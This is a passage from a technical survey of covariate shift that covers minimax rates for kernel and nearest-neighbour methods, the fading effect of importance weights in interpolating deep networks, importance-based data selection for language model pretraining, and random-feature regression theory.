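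They find that unweighted ridge regression is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided that the user lowers the penalty. The penalty biases the fit by pulling it towards smoother functions, and this bias can be up to $B$ times as large on the target as on the source. For functions of one input with about $\beta$ derivatives, the best achievable error is of order

$$\left(\frac{B}{n}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+1)},$$

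and the right penalty is smaller than the usual one by a factor of $B^{1/(2\beta+1)}$. With $\beta = 1$ and $B = 100$, the penalty should be about 4.6 times smaller, and the guaranteed error is about 22 times larger than without a shift.

The method needs only the limit $B$, not the individual weights. But ordinary cross-validation on the source would tend to choose too large a penalty, because it selects the one that suits the source. Feng and Tian describe an alternative, pseudo-labelling, which Kaizheng Wang proposed in 2023. It fits candidates with different penalties to one half of the labelled data, and uses a model fitted to the other half to predict labels for the target inputs. It then picks the candidate whose predictions are closest to those labels. According to Ge and colleagues, this is optimal for bounded ratios even if the user doesn't know how large the shift is.

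Instead of adding a penalty, a closely related method minimises the squared error over all functions whose norm is at most that of the true function. It works about as well as ridge regression without a shift, but it can fail under covariate shift. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which its error is at least of order $B^3/n^2$. With a million examples and $B = 10{,}000$, this is of order 1, whereas the ridge rate for $\beta = 1$ is about 0.05, ignoring constants.

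The reason is that once a solution reaches the norm limit, it can fit one pattern more only by fitting another less. Suppose the truth is at this limit, with all of its norm coming from a pattern that matters on the target but rarely appears in the source. Least squares can then lower its training error by fitting that pattern less and using the freed norm to fit noise elsewhere. This adds little error on the source but up to $B$ times as much on the target. Ridge regression with a small penalty can fit some noise without fitting the pattern less, because its solution may have a larger norm than the truth.

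Weights become useful when the ratio has no upper limit but the mean squared weight, $V^2 = \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)^2]$, is finite. Ma and colleagues show that ridge regression with truncated weights then reaches the rate above with $V^2$ in place of $B$, again up to logarithmic factors and under a further condition on the kernel. The error therefore depends on $n/V^2$, the effective sample size. Capping the weights at order $\sqrt{nV^2}$ does little harm. With 10,000 examples and $V^2 = 4$, the cap is 200, and at most 2% of the target population can have larger weights.

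$V^2$ can be close to 1 even if a few rare inputs have enormous weights, as in Shalizi's example of two nearly identical distributions. Truncated weights then have a much better guarantee than unweighted ridge regression. This doesn't show that unweighted ridge regression would do badly, because its guarantee has to cover every shift with the same $B$, including ones where most of the target population has a weight near $B$.

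### What is a target label worth?

Some theorists measure the shift without using the density ratio. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, compare how much probability the source and target put near each target input. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\gamma$ for which

$$P(B(x,r)) \ge C\, r^\gamma\, Q(B(x,r))$$

at every target input $x$ and every radius $r$ up to the width of the input space, which we can take to be 1. Here $P$ and $Q$ are the source and target probabilities, $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and $C$ is a positive constant. A bounded density ratio gives $\gamma = 0$. If the source fills a cube and the target lies on a flat plane through it, $\gamma = 1$, although no density ratio exists. If part of the target lies outside the source, $\gamma$ is infinite.

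They study classification when the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. In the simpler of their two settings, where the target covers its region fairly evenly, $n$ source labels are worth about

$$n^{(2\beta+d)/(2\beta+d+\gamma)}$$

target labels, where $d$ is the dimension of the target and $\beta$, at most 1, is the smoothness. With $\beta = 1$ and $d = 2$, a million source labels are worth about a million target labels if $\gamma = 0$, 10,000 if $\gamma = 2$ and 1,000 if $\gamma = 4$, ignoring constants. Additional target labels help substantially only once there are more of them than this. If the exponent is large, a few thousand can matter more than a huge source dataset.

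The method that reaches this rate pools both samples and takes an unweighted majority vote among the nearest neighbours of each new input. It needs no weights because nearby examples have similar label probabilities whichever sample they come from, and a local method does not trade accuracy in one region for accuracy in another. The lower bound holds even when both input distributions are known, so knowing the density ratio cannot improve the rate.

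In practice, $\gamma$ is unknown. Kpotufe and Martinet therefore adapt an earlier procedure for choosing which target inputs to label. It skips an input if at least half of its nearest neighbours already have labels, and repeats this test for neighbourhoods of many sizes. The procedure achieves the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability it requests no labels if the source sample is large enough.

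The transfer exponent depends on the single worst input, which can make a shift look harder than it is. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, replace it with an average over the target,

$$\rho_h(P,Q) = \int \frac{1}{P(B(x,h))}\,dQ(x),$$

and look at how fast this grows as the radius $h$ shrinks. If it grows like $h^{-a}$ with $a \ge 1$, the best error for one input is of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+a)}$.

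For example, let the target be uniform between $-1$ and 1, and let the source density be proportional to $|x|^\gamma$, so that source inputs near 0 are rare. The transfer exponent is $\gamma$, which guarantees only $a = \gamma + 1$. The integral gives $a = 1$ for $\gamma < 1$, the same as without a shift, and $a = \gamma$ for $\gamma > 1$. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the error falls as $n^{-0.5}$ instead of $n^{-0.4}$, a factor of about 4 for a million examples. The mean squared weight is infinite, so the standard guarantees for weighting don't apply, but a learner can still succeed with a simple local average.

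Pathak and colleagues find that if the density ratio is at most $B$, then in the worst case $n$ source labels and $m$ target labels are together worth $n/B + m$ target labels. For example, with $B = 100$, 10,000 source labels are worth only 100 target labels.

### Unbounded inputs and thin targets

Recent theory mostly extends these results to shifts that the older measures handle badly. In *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Zamolodtchikov (2026) notes that the transfer exponent and Pathak and colleagues' measure both fail when the inputs are unbounded. He instead uses the largest power $t$ for which the target average of $p(x)^{-t}$ is finite, where $p$ is the source density. With source labels only, the error falls as $n^{-t}$ or $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, whichever is slower. For $\beta = 1$ and one input, the shift therefore affects the rate only when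 $t$ is below 2/3. The theorems cover exponential and heavier-tailed distributions but not normal ones.

Zamolodtchikov also finds that combining source and target labels can give a lower error than using either sample alone. Suppose $t$ is 0.8 for the source, and 0.5 when computed with the target's own density. With 10,000 source and 100,000 target labels, the error is about 0.0022 from the source alone, 0.0032 from the target alone and 0.0013 from both together, ignoring constants. Combining them helps because the source has heavier tails, so it covers extreme inputs that are rare in the target sample, while the target sample is denser in the middle.

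Smoothness cannot always make up for poor coverage. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) studies a simpler task, estimating the average of a function over the target, where the squared error is normally of order $1/n$. If a similar index $t$ is below 1, the squared error cannot fall faster than about $n^{-t}$, however many bounded derivatives the function has.

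*Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) considers targets that lie close to a thin surface inside the source, such as one person's handwriting within a large collection of images. If the surface has $d$ dimensions and the inputs have $D$, then $n$ source labels are worth about $n^{(2\beta+d)/(2\beta+D)}$ target labels. For $\beta = 2$, $d = 2$ and $D = 10$, a million source labels are worth about 370. This holds while the target's distance $\rho$ from the surface is small enough. Past a threshold, the rate changes and each target label is worth about $\rho^{-(D-d)}$ source labels, which is 256 for $\rho = 0.5$.

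These results assume that some target labels are available or that the labels vary smoothly. When the target inputs are unlabelled, which is more common, the main advance is Liu and colleagues' proof that estimated, unbounded weights can be nearly as good as exact ones. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) extends the theory of weighted kernel methods to problems where the true function is outside the kernel's family. The case for weighting is stronger in these problems.

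### When unlabelled target data are not enough

Without an assumption such as smoothness, covariate shift can make learning infeasible even when the weights are small. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This is true even under strong assumptions about how the source and target are related, and even when a small family of candidates contains a perfect classifier for the target.

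For example, suppose there are $N$ equally common source inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0 in no particular pattern. The target consists either of all the inputs labelled 1 or of all those labelled 0. The learner has to choose between two classifiers, "always 1" and "always 0", one of which is perfect on the target. Every density ratio is 0 or 2, and with exact weights a single labelled example would show which classifier is right. But a learner who has only samples needs an input that appears in both, and the expected number of matches between $n$ source and $m$ target inputs is $nm/N$. With a trillion possible inputs and 100,000 examples in each sample, this is 0.01, so the learner can do little better than guess.

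Unlabelled data can replace labelled data here, since only the product $nm$ matters. Ben-David and Urner likewise describe settings in which the labelled sample can be as small as in ordinary learning if there are enough unlabelled target inputs. Kpotufe and Martinet found that unlabelled data don't improve the rate in a different problem, where labels vary smoothly and the classifier can adapt to each region separately. The classifier in the example must instead give one answer everywhere, so choosing that answer requires knowing which inputs the target contains.

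Weighting can also do serious damage. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that there are pairs of problems with indistinguishable training data in which weighting greatly improves the result in one and greatly worsens it in the other. For example, suppose the inputs fall into three regions, and the third is so rare in the source that the sample misses it:

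| Region | Share of source | Share of target | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | Right | Wrong |
| B | 40% | 20% | Wrong | Right |
| C | Almost 0% | 70% | Unknown | Unknown |

Unweighted training picks classifier 1, because it is wrong on 40% of the source and classifier 2 is wrong on 60%. Weighted training picks classifier 2, because region B is more common than region A in the target. The training data contain no evidence about which classifier is right in region C. If it is classifier 2, weighting reduces the target error from 90% to 10%. If it is classifier 1, weighting raises the error from 20% to 80%.

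### When to weight

These results lead to different advice because they rest on different assumptions about the true function and the model. In the table, $\beta$ is the smoothness of the true function, $d$ is the number of inputs, and the kernel rates are for $d = 1$.

| What the user can assume | Reasonable choice | Order of the excess target error |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains the truth, and there are many examples per parameter | Maximum likelihood without weights | $\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})/n$ |
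| The model is clearly wrong, and the weights are bounded | Weighted maximum likelihood if the sample is large; flattened weights otherwise | $\mathrm{Tr}(G_w H_w^{-1})/n$ for full weights |
| The truth suits the kernel, and no weight exceeds $B$ | Ridge regression without weights, with a smaller penalty | $(B/n)^{2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ |
| The truth suits the kernel, and only the mean squared weight $V^2$ is finite | Ridge regression with truncated weights | $(V^2/n)^{2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ |
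| The truth is smooth, there are few inputs, and $m$ target labels are available | A local average over both samples, without weights | $(n/B + m)^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ if no weight exceeds $B$ |
| Much of the target is missing from the source sample, and nothing is known about the truth there | Target labels from the missing region | No guarantee without them |

Weights are most useful when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because they determine where it should be accurate. A model that can fit every region well needs them less.

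A user who doesn't know whether the model is well-specified can fit it with and without weights. If it is, the two fits converge to the same function. A difference much larger than their sampling errors is therefore evidence that the model is wrong in a way that matters for the target. This comparison needs no target labels, but it has little power when the effective sample size is small, because the weighted fit is then so noisy that even a large difference could be due to chance.

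## Does importance weighting still work in deep networks?

A straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, and importance weights determine where its errors fall. A network that can fit every training example doesn't have to make this trade-off. If every loss is zero, multiplying the losses by positive weights leaves them at zero, so the weighted and unweighted problems have the same solutions. The weights can then affect only which of these solutions the training algorithm reaches.

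### The effect fades during training

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They weighted the loss by class, with 17 ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Early in training, the ratio strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, the ratio had no clear relation to that number.

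The networks also came to agree on individual images. For each of the 17 weightings, the label of a test image was decided by a majority vote of networks trained from nine random starting points. On average, 82% of the weightings gave an image the same label. Networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the vote removes some randomness, but the weighting seems to have mattered little more than the starting point.

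The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, this took over 100 epochs. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so weights can still make a difference in ordinary fine-tuning. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication with image networks, also found that weights had an effect early in training, which then faded.

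Importance weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, and the networks fitted the flipped labels too. They flipped the labels to make the true relation noisy, in response to the objection that a picture of a cat is a cat whatever the weights, so weighting shouldn't change the answer.

An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, preserved part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, although people often use the two for the same purpose. A deeper network still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation but not without it, and Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

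### Why the weights wear off

Classifier training usually minimizes the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, or its multiclass version, cross-entropy. The margin $z$ is the classifier's score for the example, with its sign reversed if the label is negative. For large margins, the loss is almost exactly $e^{-z}$.

Suppose a linear classifier gets every training example right. Doubling its parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite parameters minimize the loss and they keep growing during training. Because $e^{-z}$ falls so fast, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss. Gradient descent therefore tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

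Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that this remains true with any bounded positive weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple intuition for this result. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't change its distance from the boundary.

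A small example shows how the effect disappears. Take one positive and one negative training example, each with a feature of its own, so that the classifier's two parameters, $u$ and $v$, equal the two margins. With a weight of 256 on the first example, the loss is $256e^{-u} + e^{-v}$. Gradient descent from zero in very small steps gives

$$u = \log(1 + 256t), \qquad v = \log(1 + t),$$

where $t$ is the training time. The weight never adds more than $\log 256 \approx 5.5$ to the first margin, while both margins grow without limit. The ratio $u/v$ is 2.2 at $t = 100$, 1.6 at $t = 10{,}000$ and 1.3 at $t = 10^8$. It tends to 1, its value without weights.

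Convergence is very slow, because halving the weights' remaining effect requires squaring the training time. This matches Xu and colleagues' general bound, in which the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks as $1/\log t$. Training is faster when the examples closest to the boundary have the largest weights. If a linear model can't separate all the data, the weights continue to influence the part it can't separate. The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks, because it describes how large the margin becomes but not exactly where the boundary ends up.

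The example also shows why an L2 penalty helps. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)$ to the loss stops the margins from growing, so the ratio settles above 1, at 3.5 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 1.9 for $\lambda = 0.001$ and 1.5 for $\lambda = 10^{-6}$. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the shift. Dropout doesn't penalise large parameters, which is probably why it makes no difference.

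### The same result for squared loss

Squared loss does have finite solutions, but the weights still make no difference in the end. Consider a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent from zero. With weights $w_i$ and step size $\eta$, each step changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\eta\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \theta\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

Every step is a linear combination of the training inputs, so $\theta$ is always one too. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is the interpolating solution with the smallest norm. For example, with inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and labels 3 and 0, training ends at $\theta = (2,-1,1)$ for any positive weights, which affect only the path $\theta$ takes to get there.

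*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends this argument to very wide neural networks and to weights that change during training. The result covers methods that keep increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, as long as the weights converge to positive values.

They also show that a small L2 penalty isn't enough to give the weights much effect. If a wide network's training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted network by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The weights can matter much only if the penalty makes the network fit its training data noticeably worse. These theorems assume very long training and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Many practical networks don't behave this way.

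### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail of the loss causes the problem, not overparameterisation. They replace it with a tail that decays as a power of the margin $z$, such as $1/z$. In the two-example problem, gradient descent then gives $u^3 \approx 3 \times 256t$ and $v^3 \approx 3t$, so the ratio of the margins, $u/v$, stays at $256^{1/3} \approx 6.3$ however long training continues.

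Because of the cube root, the weights have to be much larger than usual. Wang and colleagues study two classes in a high-dimensional space, with $\tau$ times as many training examples in one class as in the other and equal numbers in the target. They prove that the target error of a linear classifier trained on the loss with the $1/z$ tail tends to zero if the smaller class's weight is between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$ and the classes are far enough apart. For a 10:1 imbalance, the weight should be around 1,000 instead of the usual 10. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

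This restores the influence of the weights, but their original purpose was to make the training loss an estimate of the target risk, and with cubed weights it no longer is one.

Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on neural networks. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The other was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with very unequal numbers in the four combinations of hair colour and sex. The target was balanced in both tasks. All the networks in the table fitted the training data completely, except those trained with early stopping.

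| Training method | Accuracy, cats and dogs | Accuracy, hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Cross-entropy, standard weights | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Cross-entropy, standard weights, early stopping | 62.5% | 84.9% |
| Cross-entropy, balanced subsample | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| Polynomial tail, standard weights | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Polynomial tail, tuned exponent and weights | 67.3% | 82.4% |

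The paper's headline gain of up to 9 percentage points is the difference between the tuned polynomial loss, at 67.3%, and weighted cross-entropy, at 57.8%. But unweighted cross-entropy did better here than weighted, and the gain over it is about 7 points. With standard weights and no tuning, changing the tail of the loss gained only 2.6 points over weighted cross-entropy. On hair colour, early stopping worked better than the tuned polynomial loss.

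Interpolation doesn't undermine the use of weights for early stopping either. Wang and colleagues chose when to stop by the weighted accuracy on held-out examples. As in importance-weighted cross-validation, the network hasn't fitted those examples, so the weights still affect the measured accuracy. If the effective sample size of the held-out data is large enough, weighted validation can also set the strength of an L2 penalty, which partly answers Byrd and Lipton's objection.

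### Removing examples instead of weighting them

The results on interpolation require every weight to be positive, because a weight of zero removes an example, which can change the solution. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) compared reweighting examples with removing them on the full set of celebrity photographs. Few of the photographs show blond men, so a network can do well on average by predicting hair colour from signs of a person's sex.

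Sagawa and colleagues first weighted each combination of hair colour and sex by the inverse of its frequency. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest networks fitted all the training data and had a worst-group error above 60%, even though their average error was lower. The researchers then discarded examples until the four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this smaller set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and its average error of 11.1% was about the same as that of the small weighted network.

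One explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise few examples, because memorising requires larger parameters. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 950 of 1,000 images, while the real cue is misleading for 10% of images of every kind. A network that relies on the shortcut has to memorise 50 images, and one that relies on the real cue has to memorise about 100, so training favours the shortcut. Weighting the 50 exceptions more heavily doesn't change how many images each network has to memorise. In a balanced subsample of the 50 exceptions and 50 other images, the shortcut still requires memorising 50 images but the real cue only about 10, so training favours the real cue.

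Subsampling helps less when there is no such shortcut to remove. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour from 43% to 72%, but on cats and dogs it did slightly worse than using all the data without weights.

### What carries over to covariate shift?

Almost all of these experiments weighted examples by label or group rather than by a density ratio. The mathematical results on fading apply to any bounded positive weights, including density ratios that meet those conditions. Very large ratios only delay the fading. In the two-example problem, a weight of 5,000 adds at most 8.5 to the margin, compared with 5.5 for a weight of 256.

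Losing the effect of the weights is often less harmful under covariate shift than under label shift, where a classifier that ignores the weights gives wrong probabilities. A network that has learned the true relation between inputs and labels needs no correction for covariate shift, like any well-specified model. But an interpolating network may not have learned that relation, especially in regions with little source data.

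The remedies carry over less well to covariate shift. The cubed weights come from a problem with two classes and a single imbalance ratio, and nobody has shown that cubing a density ratio is right. Cubing would also increase the variance. In the earlier example with weights of 0.25 and 4, each old patient would get 4,096 times the weight of a young one, up from 16 times. Subsampling by a density ratio is possible, but it discards labelled data, which is a serious loss when the source dataset is small.

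### Large models trained for about one pass

Large language models mostly avoid the problem because developers often train them for only about one pass through their text. Each example is new to the model, so the gradient of its loss is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the source risk, and multiplying it by the density ratio gives an unbiased estimate for the target. Training rarely repeats an example, so the model has little chance to memorise it. The loss also stays well above zero because the preceding text seldom determines the next word, so there are still errors to trade off.

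Language modelling has no separate label, because the loss depends only on the text. The weighting identity therefore holds without any assumption about $p(y\mid x)$, as long as the weights are correct and the source covers the target. However, the density ratio is hard to estimate for whole documents.

*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) estimates importance weights from word counts. Its method, DSIR, sorts the words and word pairs of each document into 10,000 buckets and counts them. It then divides the probability of those counts under a simple model of the target text by their probability under a simple model of the source text. Documents are drawn without replacement, with probabilities proportional to this ratio. Selecting 100 million documents took 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

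"Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling" used DSIR to pick training text that resembles Wikipedia and books for a BERT-sized model. After fine-tuning, the model averaged 82.3% on a standard set of language tests, compared with 80.3% for randomly selected text and 81.4% for the documents with the highest ratios. Training took four passes through the selected text, so this wasn't strictly a one-pass test, but the text contained about 6.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a model of this size could memorise.

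Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling*, group text by meaning instead. They divide it into as many as 16.7 million clusters, and the weight of a cluster $c$ is

$$w(c) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{target})}{P(c \mid \text{source})}.$$

This is correct if the source and target text within a cluster have the same distribution, which is easier to believe for small clusters. But the target frequencies of small clusters are harder to estimate from a small sample.

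They sample clusters at their target frequencies instead of multiplying the loss by the weights. In the earlier age example, weighting would use 80% of the training steps on young patients, who have a weight of only 0.25. If patients were sampled at the target frequencies, 80% of the steps would go to old patients and the gradients would be less noisy. This wastes data, which matters when labelled data are scarce but matters little with a pool of over 30 trillion tokens, from which their main models train on 120 billion. Some text may still be repeated. An average-sized cluster in their main setup has about 130 million tokens, so if it made up 1% of the target, training would go through it about nine times.

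Their results show that the weights make a difference in this setting. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on text selected to match biomedical papers, predicted 97.3% of such papers better than a model of the same size trained on the unweighted pool, but it was worse on 95.9% of the general web text. An interpolating model would have had no such trade-off on its training data, because it fits every training example.

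DSIR remains a standard point of comparison. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a model of about a billion parameters trained for one epoch on 4.1 billion tokens. *CRAFT* (2026) describes DSIR's results as comparable to expert selection, but notes that word counts miss deeper structure and patterns of reasoning.

Accurate density ratios may not be necessary. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the highest-ranked ones. In a comparison of over 500 models, training on a strong existing dataset took about 2.1 times as much computation to reach the same performance as training on the selected documents. The best share of the text to keep rose from 3% with $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training computation to 30% with $10^{23}$, even when no text was repeated.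 One plausible reason is that larger models can learn from less relevant text while losing less accuracy on the target.

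## What does theory predict for overparameterised models under covariate shift?

When a model interpolates its training data, importance weights have little lasting effect, so its target error depends on which of the many perfect fits training reaches. Theorists study this in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, and the label is a linear function of them plus noise, $y = \beta\cdot x + \varepsilon$. The covariance matrix then determines the whole input distribution, so a covariate shift can only replace the source covariance $\Sigma_S$ with a target covariance $\Sigma_T$. An estimate $\hat\beta$ has an excess target error of

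$$(\hat\beta-\beta)^\top\,\Sigma_T\,(\hat\beta-\beta).$$

This is easiest to read along the principal directions of the source, where the source inputs are uncorrelated. In the models below, the cross terms between directions average out exactly or nearly, so on average each direction contributes its squared coefficient error times the target variance along it. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) calls these target variances overlap coefficients, $r_i = v_i^\top \Sigma_T v_i$, where $v_i$ is the $i$th source direction.

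Suppose we fit a model with two inputs, whose source variances are 1 and 0.1, by least squares to 23 examples with noise of variance 1. The expected squared errors of the two coefficients are 0.05 and 0.5. If the target variances are also 1 and 0.1, the excess error is $0.05 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.10$. If they are swapped, it is $0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.505$. The total target variance is 1.1 in both cases, but the error is about five times larger in the second because most of the variance is now in the input that varied less in the source, whose coefficient is estimated less accurately.

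The general formula for least squares with $n$ examples, $d$ inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{r_i}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the source variance in direction $i$. The sum is the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1})$ from Ge and colleagues' bound for well-specified models. But the formula requires more examples than inputs, and overparameterised models are on the other side of that line.

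### Double descent

With 100 examples, noise of variance 1, inputs of equal variance and no shift, the formula gives an error of $d/(99-d)$ for $d$ inputs. This is about 1 for 50 inputs and 10 for 90, and it grows without limit as $d$ approaches 99. With more than 100 inputs, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, give its error from noise as $\sigma^2 n/(d-n-1)$, which is about 11 for 110 inputs, 1 for 200 and 0.11 for 1,000.

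As a model grows, its test error typically falls, rises to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit every training label, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Near the peak, there is essentially one way to fit the labels, including their noise, and it requires large coefficients. A bigger model can spread the noise over many small coefficients.

Besides the error from noise, the interpolator misses part of the signal, because 100 examples span only a tenth of a 1,000-dimensional space. If all directions have equal variance, it misses 90% of the signal on average, so it can predict well only when the inputs have more structure.

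### Benign overfitting

Suppose that $k$ strong directions have most of the variance and nearly all of the signal, and that there are a great many weak directions. The minimum-norm interpolator then learns the strong directions about as well as ordinary regression would, and absorbs the noise into the weak ones. A new input is almost orthogonal to the training inputs in the weak directions, so the absorbed noise hardly affects its prediction. Up to constants, the error from noise is

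$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

$R$ equals the number of weak directions when they all have the same variance. With 10 strong directions, 1,000 examples and $R = 100{,}000$, each term is 0.01.

Overfitting is benign if the model fits all the noise but its excess error still goes to zero as the data grow. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2020 when this happens. There must be few strong directions, $R$ must be large, and the total variance of the weak directions must be small compared with $n$ times the variance of a strong direction. The last condition is needed because the weak directions act like a ridge penalty, which would shrink the signal if it were too large.

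These results concern error on the source distribution. A model could still have high error on the target if the shift gives the target inputs more variance in the directions where the model has fitted noise.

### Random features

In linear regression, the number of parameters equals the number of inputs, so you can't change one without the other. Tripuraneni and colleagues separate them by studying random-feature regression, which uses a network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training fits only the output weights, so the number of hidden units, $N$, sets the number of trained parameters. They let $n$, $d$ and $N$ go to infinity with fixed ratios. In this limit, random fluctuations average out and the target error converges to a value given by a formula. Simulations with 512 inputs already agree well with the formula.

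The formula leads to an ordering of shifts by difficulty. One shift is harder than another if it moves target variance from directions with high source variance to directions with low source variance, consistently across all directions, without reducing the total. A harder shift gives a higher error, as in the two-direction example, if the total variance stays equal to the source's and the label noise isn't too large. For inputs with an average variance of 1 and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, the noise variance must be at most about 0.36. Above that, an easier shift can have the higher error.

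The order is only partial because many pairs of shifts can't be ranked. For source variances of 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, one target in the paper has variances of 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24 in the same directions, and another has 0.24, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.6. Which target gives the higher error depends on the number of hidden units and the activation function.

The other main results concern models with more features than training examples and no ridge penalty. If the total variance doesn't change, the target error never rises as features are added. For a hard shift, the difference between target and source error never rises either.

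### An exact linear relation

The same setting gives a linear relation between source and target error, and the formula shows why. With equal total variance, the target error with $N$ features is

$$E_T(N) = E_T(\infty) + \frac{n}{N-n}\,A\,S_T,$$

where $A$ depends only on the source, the noise and the activation function. $S_T$ also depends on the target covariance, but neither depends on $N$. The source error has the same form with $S_S$ in place of $S_T$. Adding features therefore lowers both errors in a fixed proportion, and plotting one against the other gives a straight line with slope $S_T/S_S$. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones.

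To see the sizes involved, let half of the directions have a source variance of 1.8 and the other half 0.2, and let the target swap them. With ReLU features, two examples per input, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the formula gives these errors:

| Features per training example | Source error | Target error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.84 | 4.93 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
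| 5 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The slope is 1.66, so lowering the source error by 0.1 lowers the target error by 0.166. Tripuraneni and colleagues describe the shrinking gap between the two errors as enhanced robustness. But the ratio of target to source error rises from 1.7 to 4.1, so by that measure the largest model is the least robust. A more modest reading is that larger models do better on both distributions here, and that most of the remaining target error can't be removed by adding features.

 

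### Accuracy on the line

Experiments had already found straight lines of this kind. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and compared their source and target accuracy on a probit scale, which stretches out values near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 models trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a later reproduction of it, CIFAR-10.2, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of source data moved it along the same line.

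The theorem explains only part of this, because it concerns squared error and varies only the number of random features, whereas Miller and colleagues found that very different methods fall on the same line. In the theory, a ridge penalty bends the line slightly, and models with fewer features than examples fall far from it.

Miller and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which each of two classes has a spherical normal distribution and the shift moves the means and changes the spread. If the direction of the move is random, every linear classifier's target accuracy on the probit scale is close to a fixed multiple of its source accuracy on that scale. With a multiple of 0.7, source accuracies of 95% and 99% correspond to target accuracies of 87.5% and 94.8%. This generally isn't a covariate shift, because moving the distributions changes the probability of each class at a given input.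 A linear relationship between source and target accuracy on the probit scale is therefore no evidence that $p(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same.

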